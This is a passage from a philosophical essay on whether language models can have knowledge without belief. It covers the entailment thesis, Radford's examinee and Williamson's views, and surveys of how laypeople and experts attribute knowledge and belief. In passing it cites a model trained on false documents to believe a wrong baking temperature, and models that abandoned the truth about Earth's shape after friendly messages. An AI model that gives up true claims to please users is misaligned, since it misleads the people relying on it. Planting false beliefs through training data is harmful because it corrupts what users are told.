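Suppose that premise 1 is true and nothing in a language model is a belief. A tourist asks a model where the Australian parliament sits, the model answers "Canberra", and the tourist gets there without trouble. Does the model know where the parliament sits? It doesn't if knowledge requires belief, as premise 2 says. Philosophers call this claim about knowledge the entailment thesis:

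Necessarily, whoever knows that p believes that p.

The thesis that knowledge requires belief concerns knowledge of facts. Knowing how to do something may not require belief, so a model without beliefs might still know how to write a sonnet.

### Reasons for the entailment thesis

Zagzebski argues in *What is Knowledge* that knowledge requires belief because people who know something take it to be true, which is what philosophers ordinarily mean by believing it. Nobody could know that Canberra is the capital of Australia while thinking that the capital is Sydney, or while regarding the question as open.

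Ordinary speech also suggests that knowledge requires belief. "Maya knows that it's raining, but she doesn't believe it" sounds wrong. "I know that it's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds contradictory too, but it is weak evidence by itself, because "It's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds just as bad, even though it can rain without the speaker believing it. The oddity of the first-person sentences might come only from saying such a thing about oneself. That wouldn't explain why the sentence about Maya's knowledge sounds wrong, since "It's raining, but Maya doesn't believe it" is an ordinary remark. So the conflict seems to be between knowing and not believing.

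People sometimes say that they don't believe what they plainly know. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walter comes home to find his house burned down and says "I don't believe it". The usual explanation is that he is finding it hard to take in. If he really didn't believe it, it would be puzzling that he then phoned his insurance company. People also say "I don't believe it, I know it", but they mean that "believe" is too weak, not that it is false, as when someone says of a bad film "I don't dislike it, I hate it".

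Some earlier philosophers thought that knowledge and belief exclude each other, and Maria Rosa Antognazza defended a version of this view in 2020. She holds that people can believe only what they do not directly apprehend. On this view, having no beliefs would not stop a model from knowing things. But a model that learned about Canberra from text has not directly apprehended it, so the view does not obviously support saying that the model knows about Canberra. The same doubt applies to people who have only read about the city.

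### Radford's unconfident examinee

Colin Radford's 1966 counterexample is harder to explain away than Walter's remark. Albert is taking a quiz on English history. Asked what year Queen Elizabeth died, he says 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but the answer is right, and so are many of his other supposed guesses. According to Radford, Albert knows that Elizabeth died in 1603, because he could not get so many answers right by luck. He must have learned the dates and never forgotten them. But he does not believe that she died then, since he doesn't trust his own answer.

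Opponents can reject either half of this description. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer hold that Albert does have the belief, tacitly, though Albert doesn't think it amounts to knowledge. Others deny that he knows the date, arguing that he isn't confident enough or, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests, that he has no justification for it from his own point of view. Many ordinary speakers side with Radford. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, by Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, offers five cases of apparent knowledge without clear belief, including a version of Radford's.

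Williamson (2015), in *Knowledge and belief*, uses two quiz contestants to argue that people like Albert have the belief. Kerry read a good history of China many years ago and has forgotten doing so. Answers about China pop into her head, and she tries them out as random guesses. They are all correct, because memory traces from the book produced them. Terry's story is the same except that his book was full of mistakes, so his answers are all wrong. Nobody can know a falsehood, so Terry can't unconsciously know what he says. If Kerry unconsciously knows her answers, it is natural to say that Terry unconsciously believes his. Kerry is no less sincere than Terry, so she must unconsciously believe hers too.

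This argument also counts against the view that models have knowledge but no beliefs. An ordinary model gives 350°F as the temperature for baking cakes, while the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents gives 450°F. Suppose the ordinary model knows the right temperature. The altered model can't know that the temperature is 450°F, because that is false. The obvious description of its state is "false belief", and if the altered model has a belief about cakes, it is hard to see why the ordinary one doesn't. Anyone who wants to avoid this result needs to describe the altered model's state in another way and explain why it isn't belief.

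Even if Radford is right about Albert, his case is not enough to show that models can have knowledge. Albert has many beliefs, including the belief that he is guessing. According to Premise 1, models have no beliefs at all, so the argument needs only the principle that anything that has knowledge has some beliefs, which is weaker than the entailment thesis. A counterexample to this principle would have to be a knower with no beliefs.

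Papineau's schmelievers may be the best candidates for knowers without beliefs. On a strict normativist view, their truth-tracking states are not beliefs. Yet a schmeliever who sees a river and walks back to it the next day to drink seems to know where the river is. One could conclude that knowledge does not require belief. It is at least as natural to conclude that schmelievers have beliefs in a looser sense of the word, and that this sense is what makes the entailment thesis appealing.

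If so, the argument uses "belief" in two senses. Premise 1 needs a demanding sense, in which a state is a belief only if a norm applies to it. Zagzebski's reason for premise 2 supports only the undemanding claim that a knower takes the proposition to be true. A model might then lack beliefs in the demanding sense and still meet the belief requirement for knowledge. A defender can reply that taking something to be true already involves the norm. Shah and Velleman's account of judgement offers some support, because it counts an affirmation as a judgement only if it is aimed at getting the truth value right. But this reply makes premise 2 depend on the same disputed theory as premise 1, so premise 2 can no longer count as common ground.

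### Knowledge that is not made out of belief

Philosophers often defend premise 2 by treating belief as an ingredient of knowledge. After Gettier, many of them looked for the missing ingredient X in the equation

knowledge = true belief + X.

Williamson thinks the long record of failed proposals is a reason to doubt that any such X exists. He compares the equation with "crimson = red + Y". Everything crimson is red, but the only natural candidate for Y is being crimson, which explains nothing. Similarly, knowing can entail believing even if nobody can analyze knowledge as belief plus other conditions. Premise 2 therefore doesn't depend on the traditional analysis of knowledge or any other.

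Williamson (2000) argues in *A State of Mind* that a state can guarantee both belief and truth without being a compound of the two. He uses an analogy from geometry. Every equilateral triangle is a triangle whose sides look equal to the naked eye, and every triangle whose sides look equal is a triangle. Being equilateral and being a triangle are geometrical properties, but having sides that look equal is not, because it depends on human eyesight. Similarly, Williamson holds that knowing that it is raining and believing that it is raining are both states of mind, while believing it truly combines a state of mind with a fact about the weather.

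Williamson also explains belief in terms of knowledge, reversing the usual order. On his view, people gain knowledge when perception and memory work as they should, and mere belief when something goes wrong. To believe something is to be in a state whose immediate effects on action resemble those of knowing it. Someone who knows that a glass contains water can drink from it for that reason, and someone who wrongly believes that it contains water also drinks, as if they knew it did.

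This account makes premise 1 harder to defend. It implies that if models have no beliefs, they have no states that affect what they do in the way that knowledge would. But the coding agent that read about a date format in a project's notes, and then wrote its import function to match, did what an agent that knew the format would have done. A sceptic could say that the agent doesn't act at all, or that nothing in it is similar enough to knowing. Either way, the sceptic has to make a claim about knowledge and action before ruling out belief.

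### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Some philosophers and scientists would credit models with their own kind of knowledge. Yildirim and Paul (2023) begin *From task structures to world models* by asking GPT-4 two questions, ten times each. When asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When asked the same question in less familiar words, with "sphere" and "cube" in place of "ball" and "box", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten.

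Although GPT-4 is now an old model, the example shows the distinction Yildirim and Paul want to draw. They say a system has instrumental knowledge when it can do a wide range of tasks well, with answers that are mostly relevant and close to the truth. They suggest that a language model acquires this knowledge by working out what task a text sets. For instance, "TL;DR" signals that a summary comes next, so a model that recognises the task will predict the next words better. In the question about balancing, the task might be to compare how plausible two phrases are. A model could do this well for "ball" and "box", which people often write about together, but badly for "sphere" and "cube".

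A person answers both questions by imagining the objects, which draws on what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge. This knowledge depends on a world model, by which they mean a representation that preserves the causal structure of what it represents. A representation preserves structure when related things have representations that are related in a corresponding way. A map, for example, preserves spatial structure. Sydney lies north-east of Canberra, and on an ordinary map the dot for Sydney is above and to the right of the dot for Canberra. A world model of the ball and the box would also have to capture what happens when someone pushes them.

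Yildirim and Paul think a system could have instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge. Their example is machine translation, which may succeed by tracking how phrases in two languages correspond, without any shared picture of the physical world. But they also think predicting text could produce some worldly knowledge. A model has far too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to compress that text. One good way to compress many descriptions of falling objects is to represent how objects fall. They admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models do this for the world at large.

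Yildirim and Paul's best evidence is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. They also mention a model trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences, from which researchers could read roughly which parts of the folded protein touch each other. Evidence from ordinary text was weaker. In one study, the similarities between a model's representations of colours correlated with similarities in human colour perception at only about 0.2. Colour is simple and people write about it a great deal, so Yildirim and Paul expected models to do worse at learning the structure of physical situations. Othello-GPT also had more than a million training examples for one small board, with a separate token for each square, whereas ordinary writing about the physical world isn't divided so neatly.

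Yildirim and Paul therefore expect a model to learn only as much about the world as its usual tasks require. A rough idea of how liquids move is enough to predict whether a spill will run left or right, but not to trace its exact path. If they are right, models should do well on questions that need only a rough idea, and increasingly badly as questions require finer detail. Researchers can test this prediction without deciding what counts as knowledge.

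Paul has since proposed a taxonomy of knowledge that runs from simple animals to language models. A bee that flies back to a flower bed seems to know where the flowers are, though many people would hesitate to say that it has beliefs. But the bee is a counterexample to premise 2 only if it has no beliefs, and people may hesitate just because they associate the word "belief" with people who can say what they think.

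### Maps, tools and category mistakes

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reply to Yildirim and Paul that "the map does not know the way home". People need knowledge to make a map and to use it, but the map has none, however accurately it preserves the structure of the land. The same is true of an abacus and, they say, of a language model. All three are tools that people use for their own purposes. In their view, a language model has no tasks of its own, and its answers count as true and relevant only by our standards.

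Goddu and colleagues' argument that models know nothing does not depend on whether models have beliefs, so it could succeed even if premise 2 is false. The argument works well for a model that only assigns probabilities to words. It is less convincing for an agent that looks for a file, finds it missing and changes its plan, since no map does anything like that. Working for someone else does not rule out knowledge either, since a sheepdog carries out the farmer's task and knows where the sheep are. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the dog also has needs and aims of its own, which it had before anyone trained it.

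They also argue that a model can't become the thing it models. That is true of some models, since a computer model of a storm makes nothing wet, but a model steam engine does run on steam. To decide which of these cases knowledge resembles, we would have to know what knowledge consists in, and we can't learn that from the word "model".

Goddu and colleagues also object that no amount of prediction gives a system the idea of making something happen. Someone watching coloured lights on a wall repeat the sequence green, yellow, red could predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the pattern, or what would change it. They think people acquire the idea of making something happen through their own goal-directed actions and by seeing other people's. They add that psychologists already use "instrumental knowledge" in a different sense, for what people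 and animals learn about how their actions affect outcomes, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

The traffic light example is a good objection to inferring causal knowledge from successful prediction alone. But text, unlike a sequence of colours, includes people's accounts of what they did and what happened as a result. Some later training also closely resembles the rat's, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for some answers and not others. Coding agents can also change a line of a program, run it and see whether the error has gone. Goddu and colleagues would deny that any of this is action, since they hold that language models don't really do anything. If so, the disagreement is about agency, and the evidence from long tasks bears on it more directly than the traffic light example does.

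Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, start from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. They argue that language models lack all three components, and that crediting the models with human-like knowledge is a category mistake, meaning that it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing. They propose the separate term "knowledgeS", for simulated knowledge, and apply it both to the statistical links between words inside a model and to the structured text the model produces.

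Krzanowski and Lipińska's argument is partly confused about truth. They say that models do not seek or evaluate truth, but the truth condition in the traditional analysis of knowledge requires only that the proposition be true, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true whoever writes it. Caring about truth may matter to whether a model has beliefs, but it is not a further condition on knowledge. Justification is a separate question, and Krzanowski and Lipińska themselves note that a reliabilist might attribute knowledge to animals or machines.

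That leaves belief, which they define as a mental state that only humans and some animals have. They conclude that attributing beliefs to machines would mean redefining the word. But whether machines can have mental states is the question at issue, and they can't settle it by definition. They also allow that future AI, perhaps with a different architecture, might have justified true beliefs. If they are right about that, the concept of knowledge can apply to machines, and the mistake in attributing knowledge to today's models is about what those models can do.

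### New knowledge or a new meaning

Yildirim and Paul's notion of instrumental knowledge does not refute the argument that models know nothing, because that argument is about ordinary knowledge. Yildirim and Paul identify worldly knowledge with what philosophers analyse when they ask what it takes to know a proposition, and the analysis they quote includes belief. So if models have no beliefs, then on this account they have no worldly knowledge either. A defender of the argument could still accept that models have plenty of instrumental knowledge.

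People can use a word in a new way and still be talking about the same thing. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, but when physicists discovered the electron, they concluded that atoms have parts, and nobody thought they had started using the word for something else. But a bank that began to call its loans "gifts" would not have discovered that some gifts have to be repaid. Accepting knowledge without belief might be a discovery about knowledge or a change in what the word means, depending on what made the word useful in the first place.

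The philosopher Edward Craig thought that people need the concept of knowledge to identify reliable informants. An informant may not need beliefs to serve that purpose. A tourist who wants the name of a city can get it from a reliable model as well as from a person who believes what they say. Craig was willing to accept an account of knowledge that fits this purpose even if it conflicts with intuitions about particular cases, so the oddity of saying "It knows, but it doesn't believe" would not be decisive. But a thermometer also reliably indicates the temperature, and few people would say that it knows the temperature. Someone who relies on Craig's idea has to explain why a language model is an informant and a thermometer is only an instrument.

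Hilary Kornblith takes knowledge to be a natural kind, like gold. On his approach, we investigate what clear examples of knowledge have in common, such as a person seeing that a cup is on a table. Intuitions help us pick out the examples but don't determine what knowledge is. If belief is part of what the examples have in common, a model without beliefs would have only something that resembles knowledge, as fool's gold resembles gold. But models would have knowledge, even if it sounded wrong to say so, if what unites the examples is something models also have, such as a reliable way of tracking facts and using them.

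Williamson's work suggests that the concept of knowledge also helps explain what people do. A reporter who knows that a politician is at home will probably keep knocking when nobody answers, whereas one who merely has a true belief that he is at home will probably give up sooner. If instrumental knowledge is to play the same role, it should explain when a model persists and when it gives up. The models that stopped defending the truth about the Earth's shape after a few friendly messages cast some doubt on whether it can, though other models held out for longer.

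None of these approaches makes the dispute purely verbal. If everyone stopped using the word "knowledge", Yildirim and Paul would still predict that models can recover some of the world's causal structure from text, and Goddu and colleagues would still deny that prediction could ever produce a grasp of causes. The dispute would be purely verbal if the two sides agreed on these points and differed only over whether to write "knowledge", "instrumental knowledge" or "knowledgeS".

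### From knowledge to belief

The entailment thesis can support the opposite conclusion about belief. Compare two arguments:

| | Against knowledge | For belief |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | Whatever knows something believes it | Whatever knows something believes it |
| Premise about models | Models believe nothing | Models know some things |
| Conclusion | Models know nothing | Models believe some things |

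Both arguments are valid and share the premise that knowledge entails belief, so that premise gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The choice depends on whether it is more plausible that models believe nothing or that they know some things. Someone who is surer that a model knows the capital of France than of any theory about the norms of belief will reject a theory that implies models believe nothing.

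Hofweber and colleagues object to this argument's premise that models plainly know things. They don't object to the entailment thesis, which they call almost universally accepted, or to the conclusion, since they allow that some post-trained models may have beliefs. People can learn from a model, but they can also learn from a dictionary or from tracks in the snow, which don't know anything. To show that the model itself knows something, one would have to show that it holds the information in the right kind of state.

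Hofweber and colleagues treat knowledge as belief that is true and especially well supported, so on their view a model that knows something must also believe it. Arguing from a model's knowledge to its beliefs is then close to circular, since we would have to find the belief before we could be sure of the knowledge. Williamson's approach avoids this difficulty. If knowledge is not built out of belief, we could have evidence that a model knows something before settling whether it believes anything, just as we can see that a scarf is crimson without first establishing that it is red.

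Williamson's account of action suggests what that evidence might be. He holds that you can act on a fact as your reason only if you know it. The coding agent added an exception because an American supplier's file put the month before the day. If that fact was the agent's reason, then the agent knew it, and so believed it. But "because" does not always introduce a reason of this kind. When a boiler comes on because the room is cold, we don't conclude that the boiler knows the room is cold.

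Unlike the boiler, the agent can use the same fact for other purposes, combine it with what it has read elsewhere, and change course when a test fails. These abilities are good grounds for treating the fact as the agent's reason. But a dispositionalist would say, on the same grounds, that the agent believes the month comes first, so a sceptic who was not persuaded that this behaviour shows belief has little reason to accept that it shows knowledge.

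## Surveys on who is said to know and believe

Philosophers often defend the entailment thesis by pointing out that it sounds odd to say Maya knows it's raining but doesn't believe it. That is partly a claim about how people talk, so researchers can test it with surveys.

### Knowing without believing

For *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offered passers-by on the Madison campus of the University of Wisconsin a candy bar for filling in a short questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question, either about what the main character knew or about what the character believed. Thirty people answered each version. The table gives the percentages who said yes, starting with a story based on Radford's examinee:

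| Story | Knows | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics in an exam and thinks she is guessing when she correctly writes that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. | 87 | 37 |
| Jamie has just seen a film in which aliens fly out of taps, and shouts at a friend not to turn one on. Does she know that only water will come out? | 83 | 30 |
| Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that athletes are as capable as her other students, but keeps treating them as less capable. | 63 | 23 |
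| Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it. | 67 | 50 |
| Tim sees constant signs that his wife is having an affair, and angrily denies it. | 87 | 67 |

Across all five stories, 77 per cent attributed knowledge and 41 per cent attributed belief. The difference was statistically significant for the stories about Kate, Jamie and Juliet, but not for those about Ben and Tim.

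People may just avoid "believes" when "knows" would also be true, since saying that Kate believes something can suggest that she doesn't know it. To test this, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wrote a version in which Kate puts down 1613, the wrong answer, so she can't know it. Only 27 per cent said that she believed it. The researchers also described a man watching a tree fall in his back yard, and nearly everyone said that he believed it had fallen.

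Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked another 40 people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and 21 said yes. They put little weight on this answer, because non-philosophers sometimes also deny that what people know has to be true. They also don't think a vote can settle the philosophical question. But they argue that if many speakers see nothing wrong with knowledge without belief, philosophers can't defend the entailment thesis just by calling it obvious.

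Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. Someone who can juggle six balls may still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet can act on what she has learned about athletes, but she tends not to. By this standard, a model that can produce the right answer about Australia's capital but often fails to use it might know the answer without clearly believing it. But they add that perhaps nobody has such a capacity without at least a little of the tendency. They regard their characters as borderline believers, so their stories, like Radford's, don't give an example of someone who knows something without believing it at all.

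### Dogs, God and a cash register

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, asked people what less ordinary subjects know and believe. According to Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, these subjects included God, a cash register and a border collie called Cassie, who barks four times when asked what two plus two is. Of the people asked both whether Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether she believes it, 28 per cent said that she knows it but doesn't believe it.

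The largest effect came from a story about Karen, whose parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but she answers "true" when a physics exam says that the earth revolves around the sun, and gets full marks. Forty-six per cent of the people who read this story said that Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it. Murray and colleagues conclude that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent, which may involve a feeling of conviction.

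If ordinary speakers think this, they could consistently say that a language model knows the capital of Australia but deny that it believes anything, because they don't think it feels convinced. But Karen's story is weak evidence of this. It describes her as accepting what her parents taught her and holding that the earth does not go round the sun, and this wording almost states that she doesn't believe it does. In the comments on his blog post about these studies, *Problematizing B Condition on Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2013) agreed that such wording is a problem. Readers may also find it hard to say that anyone doesn't know such a familiar fact, or when they say Karen knows it, they may mean only that she knows what the course taught.

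The cash register is the closest of these cases to a language model, because many people would deny that it has any beliefs. Buckwalter and colleagues left it out of their follow-up experiments, saying it is unclear how people understand mental words when they apply them to machines. A shop assistant who says that the cash register "knows" the price of a lamp may mean only that somebody has stored the price in it. Similarly, a user who says that a chatbot knows the capital of Australia might mean only that the answer is stored in it.

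### Thin and thick belief

An occurrent belief is a thought that someone consciously endorses, while a dispositional belief is information available to the mind. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that Kate has only a dispositional belief about the date, because it is in her memory but she can't consciously endorse it. People know plenty of arithmetic while asleep, so the belief that knowledge requires can't be occurrent.

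Before testing this idea, Rose and Schaffer strengthened the case against the entailment thesis. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had asked some people whether Kate knew the date and others whether she believed it, so nobody had said both that she knew it and that she didn't believe it. When Rose and Schaffer asked the same 35 people both questions, 18 gave that pair of answers. The results were similar when they asked whether Kate "actually" knew and believed it, so people were not just describing how things seemed to her.

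Rose and Schaffer also work out what would happen if everyone accepted the entailment thesis for dispositional belief but half of the respondents took "believe" in the occurrent sense. All of those people would deny that Kate believes the date. If 87 per cent said that she knows it, the percentage saying that she believes it would be

½ × 87 = 43.5,

which is not far from the 37 per cent that Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel found. Rose and Schaffer offer the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows how an ambiguous word could produce most of the gap.

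They then reworded the question about belief, explaining that Kate could count as believing the date if her memory still contained it, even if she couldn't recall it. Buckwalter and colleagues report that about 60 per cent now attributed both knowledge and belief. This is weaker support than it looks, because the question defined belief as stored information just after a story in which Kate memorised the date. Even so, about 30 per cent of those who said that Kate knew the date still denied that she believed it. *A Knobe Effect for Belief Ascriptions* used stories about people whose actions have good or bad side effects, and its participants were also more confident in attributing knowledge than dispositional belief.

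Buckwalter and colleagues explain the cases of Karen and Cassie with a different distinction, between thin and thick belief. Thin belief is representing something as true and storing it as information. Thick belief adds something, such as endorsing the claim, caring about it or acting on it. They hold that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that the earlier experiments led people to think about thick belief.

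They recruited 329 people online for Karen's story and 322 for Cassie's, and divided each group into three. One third saw the original story and questions. Another third read an extra passage in which the character endorses the claim: Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, and Cassie barks the right answer to help dogs that are stuck. The last third read the original story but had to say whether the character "thinks" the claim is true "at least on some level". The results, in percentages, were:

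| Version | Karen believes or thinks it | Karen knows it but doesn't believe or think it | Cassie believes or thinks it | Cassie knows it but doesn't believe or think it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 37 | 48 | 16 |
| Character endorses the claim | 61 | 29 | 66 | 16 |
| "At least on some level" | 66 | 12 | 70 | 8 |

With the third wording, few people said that someone knew something without thinking it. In other studies, 10 to 20 per cent of people have said that someone knows something false. Buckwalter and colleagues conclude that speakers accept the link between knowledge and thin belief about as firmly as they accept that knowledge must be true.

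But the words "at least on some level" make it easy to say yes. In a follow-up with 64 people, Buckwalter and colleagues put the phrase in both questions, and 80 per cent said that Karen knows that the earth goes round the sun, compared with 47 per cent when the question about knowledge lacked it. So the phrase may account for much of the increase in attributions of belief. But only 8 per cent said that she knows it but doesn't think it, and the phrase can't easily explain that, because it was in both questions.

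Schwitzgebel sees a rough consensus in these studies that if someone knows a fact, it must have registered with them in some way, but they don't have to live by it as a full believer would. He calls this "something broadly like a belief condition" and thinks the question of how to define it more precisely is wide open.

If that is right, premise 2 is true in ordinary speech only when "belief" has a fairly thin sense, and the argument against knowledge in models works only if premise 1 is true in the same sense. Anyone making the argument would have to show that models don't even represent anything as true and store it. Buckwalter and colleagues remark that it sounds unusual to say that a simple computer believes what it represents, but much less unusual to say that on some level it thinks so. A normativist may reply that taking something to be true already involves a norm, but that claim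 needs a philosophical argument, and people's answers about Karen don't supply one.

### A survey of philosophers and computer scientists

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked specialists both what knowledge is and whether language models have it. They start from five definitions by philosophers and turn each into a condition that a model could meet. In the simplest, knowledge is true belief, but belief has to be coherent. Write B(p) for "the model has high confidence in p", compared with alternatives such as Sydney in place of Canberra. The model then believes p in the stronger sense, written B⁺(p), if and only if

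B(p) ∧ ∀q[(p ⇒ q) → B(q)] ∧ ¬∃q[B(q) ∧ (q ⇒ ¬p)].

In words, the model is confident of p, it is confident of everything that follows from p, and it is confident of nothing that implies that p is false. It knows p if and only if

p ∧ B⁺(p).

Fierro and colleagues tried this on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its answers included the claims that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two claims imply that platypuses are not mammals, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model does not know, in this sense, that platypuses are mammals.

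That seems strict. A person who says that birds fly and that penguins don't has not forgotten that penguins are birds, because "birds fly" allows exceptions. The definition's second clause is even stricter. Every mathematical theorem follows from any proposition, so nobody could know that platypuses are mammals without believing every theorem. The last of the five definitions avoids this by requiring only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right, and Llama meets it.

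The survey had 105 respondents, whom Fierro and colleagues found through mailing lists and personal contacts. About 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. They read an invented story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements about what it is to know this, from 1 for complete disagreement to 5 for complete agreement. The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreeing and 4 and 5 as agreeing:

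| Definition | Condition for a model to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes it in the stronger sense | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model believes it and can give some rationale | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
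| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Accurate prediction | the model probably has true beliefs about p and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Both groups' favourite definitions include belief, which fits premise 2, but Fierro and colleagues did not ask either group whether knowledge is possible without belief. The philosophers who rejected the definition of knowledge as true belief probably thought that knowledge requires more than true belief. Fierro and colleagues cite Williamson for the definition of knowledge as basic, but its low score does not show that respondents reject his view. He holds that knowledge entails truth and belief, whereas an entry in a knowledge bank guarantees neither. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" discouraged some respondents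 from agreeing with their statement about accurate prediction.

On language models themselves, the two groups were further apart:

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Can they have knowledge in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The rest were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. "Now" meant 2024, and models have changed a lot since, so the answers to the second question are less likely to be out of date. They are also more relevant to the argument that models cannot have knowledge. Only a third of the philosophers agreed with that conclusion, and at least a fifth denied that the models of 2024 had knowledge but did not rule out that models could have it in theory.

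Eleven per cent of the philosophers is only about six people, all of them volunteers. The survey also didn't ask people who said no for their reasons. A philosopher who thinks that knowledge requires intellectual virtue, for example, could grant that a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but deny that the model knows this, on the grounds that it doesn't aim at the truth.

Fierro and colleagues suggest that the groups disagree about models because they define knowledge differently. This is a reasonable guess, and Millière and Buckner warn that people in different disciplines use psychological words differently and risk misunderstanding one another. But the computer scientists also reported understanding language models better, which could equally explain their answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the individuals who accept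 the less demanding definitions are also the ones who say models know things.

### Asking the public about chatbots

Suppose that 60 per cent of the public said that a chatbot knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and only 20 per cent said that it believes this. The experiments on Kate, Karen and the cash register suggest three explanations. People might reject the entailment thesis. They might accept it for thin belief and deny only that the chatbot has any conviction. Or they might be using "knows" as the shop assistant does when talking about the cash register.

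A few more questions could help separate these explanations. Researchers could put all the questions to the same people, and ask whether the chatbot thinks "at least on some level" that Canberra is the capital. They could also ask whether a printed atlas knows it. Anyone who says yes is using "knows" for stored information. Finally, they could describe a chatbot that answers "Sydney" and ask whether it has a false belief. Williamson's argument about the two quiz contestants suggests that people who say the first chatbot knows the capital should find it natural to say that the second has a false belief. If they didn't, that would be better evidence that they separate knowledge from belief in machines.

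Answers like these would show how people use the words and whether the entailment thesis is part of common usage, but not whether any chatbot has beliefs. Similarly, when English speakers called whales fish, a survey would have recorded their usage accurately but would not have shown whether whales are fish.

How people use the word "believe" matters more on Schwitzgebel's view of belief than on most others. Researchers could test his prediction about how people will come to talk about robots by repeating the same survey every few years. A normativist could accept the results and say that people had started to use "believe" more loosely.

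## Justification, understanding and what users can learn from a model

A model with no beliefs, and therefore no knowledge, might still have good grounds for what it writes, understand its subject or reason well, since each of these relates to belief in a different way. A user might also gain knowledge or understanding from a model that had neither.

### Grounds and justified belief

Suppose a doctor reads a blood test that strongly suggests her patient has diabetes. Even before she makes up her mind, she has good grounds for believing that he has it, which is called propositional justification. Doxastic justification also requires her to believe it on those grounds. Her belief would lack doxastic justification if she held it only because the patient reminded her of a diabetic uncle.

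An assistant that has just looked up the address of the Australian parliament contains evidence about where it is, but having grounds takes more than that. The sheet of paper with the doctor's test result on it also contains evidence, and it has no grounds for anything. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is whatever that person knows. If he is right, and knowledge requires belief, then something with no beliefs has no evidence, and it is hard to see how it could have grounds. Other philosophers count experiences as evidence too, but that gives a model evidence only if it has experiences. The undecided doctor lacks only one belief, so her case is a poor guide to whether something with no beliefs could have grounds.

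Cappelen and Dever think that models have beliefs, because models answer questions reliably. They consider the objection that a model is cut off from the world and so has no evidence, justification or knowledge. They first reply that models can usually give reasons. When they asked ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it cited the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics about taboo subjects and the later bands it inspired.

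A sceptic can answer that ChatGPT produced the reasons the same way it produced the "yes", so Cappelen and Dever also have to say where its evidence comes from. This is easy when you tell a model what colour your car is and then ask it, because its evidence is what you said. It is harder to say what evidence it has that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever think it is too simple to say that the model was told this in its training text, because a model in training doesn't yet understand English and so can't be told anything. Models also know things that were not in the text and reject things that were.

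Cappelen and Dever suggest that when a model is asked for the capital of Mongolia, its inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" is itself the evidence for that answer. English speakers notice at once that "The cat mat the on sat" is ungrammatical, often without being able to state the rule. Their reaction is good evidence because it comes from long exposure to English. A model's inclinations come from long exposure to text, and Cappelen and Dever propose that these inclinations may work like a sense that people lack, through which the model perceives what the capital is. They allow that this may count as evidence only if the word is used more broadly than usual.

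The comparison with grammar is weak because what counts as grammatical English depends on how English speakers talk, so exposure to their speech is exposure to the facts about grammar, whereas which city is the capital of Mongolia does not depend on what people write about it. A model trained on a corpus that mostly called Sydney the capital of Australia would be inclined to say "Sydney" in the same way. This doesn't refute the proposal, since evidence can mislead, but it means that the inclination is good evidence only where the training text is a good guide to the facts. A process reliabilist could reach much the same result more simply by saying that a model's beliefs are justified on subjects where its training yields mostly true ones. The proposal also treats the same inclination as both the core of the belief and the evidence for it, but believing something is not normally evidence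 that it is true.

### Understanding without belief

Some philosophers think that understanding why the tides rise and fall is knowing the explanation. If so, understanding requires belief if knowledge does. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, sides with their opponents, who think that people can understand things without knowing an explanation, and that someone can believe a correct explanation and hardly understand it.

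Finnur Dellsén argued in 2017 that understanding requires neither belief nor justification. On his account, you understand a phenomenon if you grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. You have to accept the model, in the sense of treating it as given when you explain and predict things, but you don't have to believe it. For example, a physicist can explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire by treating the gas molecules as points that take up no space, even though she doesn't believe they are.

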